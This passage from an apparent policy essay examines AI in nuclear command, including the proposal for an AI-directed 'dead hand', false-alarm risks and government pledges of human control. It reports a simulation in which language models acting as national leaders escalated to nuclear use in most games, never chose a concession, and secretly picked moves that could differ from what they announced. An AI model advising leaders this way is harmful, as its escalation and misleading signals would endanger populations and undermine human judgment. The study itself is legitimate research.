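The crisis figure is less reassuring than it looks, because false alarms also become more common in a crisis, when armed forces move, run exercises and fire test missiles. Somebody also has to estimate the chance of attack, which is a political judgment that satellite data can't provide.

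The figure for two detectors shows why American procedures look for both satellite and radar evidence. That figure assumes the detectors fail separately, but in 1979 the training data reached several command posts at once. An AI program that checked each sensor against the others could catch errors that a tired officer would miss, but one that merged all the sensors into a single confidence score could hide the disagreement that should have made people suspicious.

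Nobody can properly test a system that would launch nuclear weapons on its own. Engineers would need centuries of data from ordinary days to confirm a rate of one false alarm in 274 years, and they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train the system on.

### The case for automatic retaliation

Lowther and McGiffin argue that technology is shrinking the six minutes a president has to respond to an attack. They quote a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact, and they also worry about stealthy missiles that fly low and follow roundabout routes. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president responded, the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

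"America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" discusses three traditional options. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they came under the same pressure and agreed to negotiate. The fourth option is a system "based on artificial intelligence". The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the launch. The article acknowledges that this goes further than the Soviet system Perimeter, because the AI system would act on its own assessment.

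Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted the proposal's eerie similarities to the Soviet system, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, answered within a month that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue". The proposal is more careful than its title. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI is "no panacea", and that a program can learn Go by playing it repeatedly but can't learn nuclear war that way. They mainly want someone to deal with the shrinking decision time. Five years later they repeated the case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, pointing to the growth of China's arsenal and to Russia's nuclear threats.

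An automatic launch would not save anyone from missiles already in the air. The threat of one could help only by convincing an enemy beforehand that an attack would fail. Submarines already provide most of that deterrence, because an enemy that destroyed Washington and every silo would still face them. The ability to strike back after such an attack is Lowther and McGiffin's own first option, and the United States has had much of it for decades.

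Making the decision faster also wouldn't help against a stealthy missile that the sensors miss. AI that detected such missiles sooner would be useful, but it would give the president more time to decide and so weaken the case for handing the decision to a machine.

If false alarms occur on one in 100,000 days, a system that fired on every alarm would have about a 17 percent chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within 50 years. If the daily chance of a real attack is one in a million, the chance of one over the same period is about 1.8 percent. Even if automatic retaliation deterred every real attack, it would add far more danger than it removed. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that requiring two independent detectors to agree would make the accident risk tiny. That would be true if the detectors really were independent and no enemy or hacker learned to fool both.

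A president could still die before giving an order, but states have dealt with this problem without machines. In the 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach him. Every British prime minister writes a letter to the captains of the missile submarines, saying what to do if the government no longer exists. Both arrangements have their own dangers, but a captain has time to find out that London has been destroyed before opening the letter.

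A government might also automate nuclear launch to frighten its neighbours. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and their earlier survey experiments suggested that people find such threats more credible when human control is weaker. The tactic resembles throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken. It works only if the other driver sees it, and it is disastrous if both drivers do it. A government that automated launch for this reason would gain credibility by giving up the power to change its mind, which is the core of political control.

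### Where AI is entering now

No state is known to have given an AI system the authority to launch. The more immediate question is how AI could affect the work that comes before a launch decision. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that American early warning is already partly automated, and that AI could change how the system processes and checks information and presents it to officials. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment, so officials are making choices about AI's role now.

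The Pentagon doesn't seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" in the department's adoption of AI. It is doing some work on cybersecurity for the command network, but its main effort is in planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

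Using AI to defend the network from hackers takes no decision away from the president. But if AI assesses an alarm, the president could keep sole authority over the launch and still base the decision on a judgment that no person had made. If a screen in Colorado shows 97 percent confidence that an attack is real, the officers have perhaps two minutes to disagree, and the president has a few more. At Minab, a person kept the final authority but apparently didn't know that the target was a school.

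AI could also influence a launch decision through advice. A president or an aide could ask a language model what the enemy will do next and how to respond. Little is known about how a model would behave in a real crisis, but researchers have run some simulations.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

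Payne separates four levels, which press reports have tended to run together:

- **Nuclear signalling:** alerts, forward deployments or a demonstration explosion, with no weapon used against anyone.
- **Tactical use:** an actual nuclear strike, for example on a military target.
- **Strategic threat:** a threat to destroy the other side's cities.
- **Strategic war:** an attack on the capital and the population.

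| Share of each model's games that reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The paper reports that both sides signalled in 95 percent of games, and that at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both figures but attributes Gemini's rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2. It also reports GPT-5.2's all-out wars without explaining that the simulation caused them. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's lesser moves into all-out war. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

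Even the second 95 percent figure may be slightly too high. Payne numbers the options by severity and ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a player that made the threat without firing anything would seem to count as crossing the tactical threshold. Payne mentions three such threats made before either side had used a weapon.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing badly. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, reaching tactical nuclear use in one game out of six and losing every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look safe, but a president would be most tempted to ask for help under time pressure.

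The rates are weak evidence about a real crisis because the rules rewarded players with territory for escalating further than their opponents. Threatening cities earned much less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use a small one first. Some instructions strongly encouraged a launch. In one scenario, players read that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act meant certain destruction. Payne's deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so the effect of time pressure can't be fully separated from the effect of a more frightening story.

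No people played the game under the same rules, so we can't tell from it whether the models were more warlike than human leaders would have been. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently.

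Simulations can expose a weakness before anyone relies on a system. If a model's behavior changes under a deadline in even one game, that proves it can happen, but peaceful games can't rule it out, however many are run. Simulations also can't measure the knowledge Petrov had that the people under the missiles were real.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons. Britain said the same year that it would maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. France and Britain have also promised human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions".

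The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, where AI is most likely to enter. The statement by the United States and China on 16 November 2024 is narrower. It affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which a president could satisfy by approving whatever a machine recommended. The statement was still the first such promise China had made jointly with the United States.

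American law is closer to the narrow version. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The policy covers the execution of an order more clearly than the information on which the order is based, and it sets no penalty for violations. A 2023 bill to deny funding to any system able to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control did not pass.

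The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the broadest text, because it calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution is not legally binding.

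The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that no nuclear weapons state supported it. It is odd that three governments which had promised human control opposed a text demanding it. They may have disliked the scope of the demand, or the resolution's references to eliminating nuclear weapons. Their votes suggest that they prefer promises they word themselves, but don't show that they want machines to launch missiles.

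In November 2026 a wider agreement looked possible. Negotiators for China, Russia and the United States had spent weeks discussing AI in nuclear command before their leaders met in Shenzhen, according to the South China Morning Post's *Исторический договор* (2026). A source called the subject an easy win. But Russia had never openly backed the American and Chinese position and was wary of limits on its armed forces.

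*China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention AI. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the declaration gives no time frame for the dialogue and contains no arms-control commitments.

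### Could anyone check?

Traditional arms control relies on counting weapons. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* notes.

Software is much harder to inspect than a silo. No government will show a rival its warning system, because the rival could learn how to blind it. Even if inspectors read the code, they couldn't be sure the same code was running the next day. A state could also keep an automatic mode switched off in peacetime, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, so inspectors would see only people running the system.

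Some parts of the promise are easier to check. Inspectors could confirm that a launch crew has to turn keys by hand, or watch an exercise in which officers receive and verify an order. These checks would show that people carry out the final steps, which few expect AI to take over, but would reveal almost nothing about who or what had assessed the warning.

Governments also have reasons to keep the launch decision. A dictator who fears a coup will not want missiles that can fire without permission, and no leader wants to start a war because a warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. The lack of verification may therefore not matter much for launch authority. It matters more for warning and advice, because governments can hand these over gradually in what looks like ordinary modernisation, and they face pressure to do so when a rival seems to be getting faster. The Arms Control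 Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into working safeguards.

A government can announce that it will not launch on warning alone, and can move more of its weapons to submarines to give rivals a reason to believe it. This safeguard requires no access to anyone's software, and it would give the government's leaders hours to question an alarm, whether a person or a program raised it.

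Sharing warning data would help too, though less than it seems, because a state that really was attacking would lie. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow to exchange information about missile launches, but it never opened. It would have been most useful for false alarms like the one caused by a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Norway had told Russia about that launch weeks in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews.
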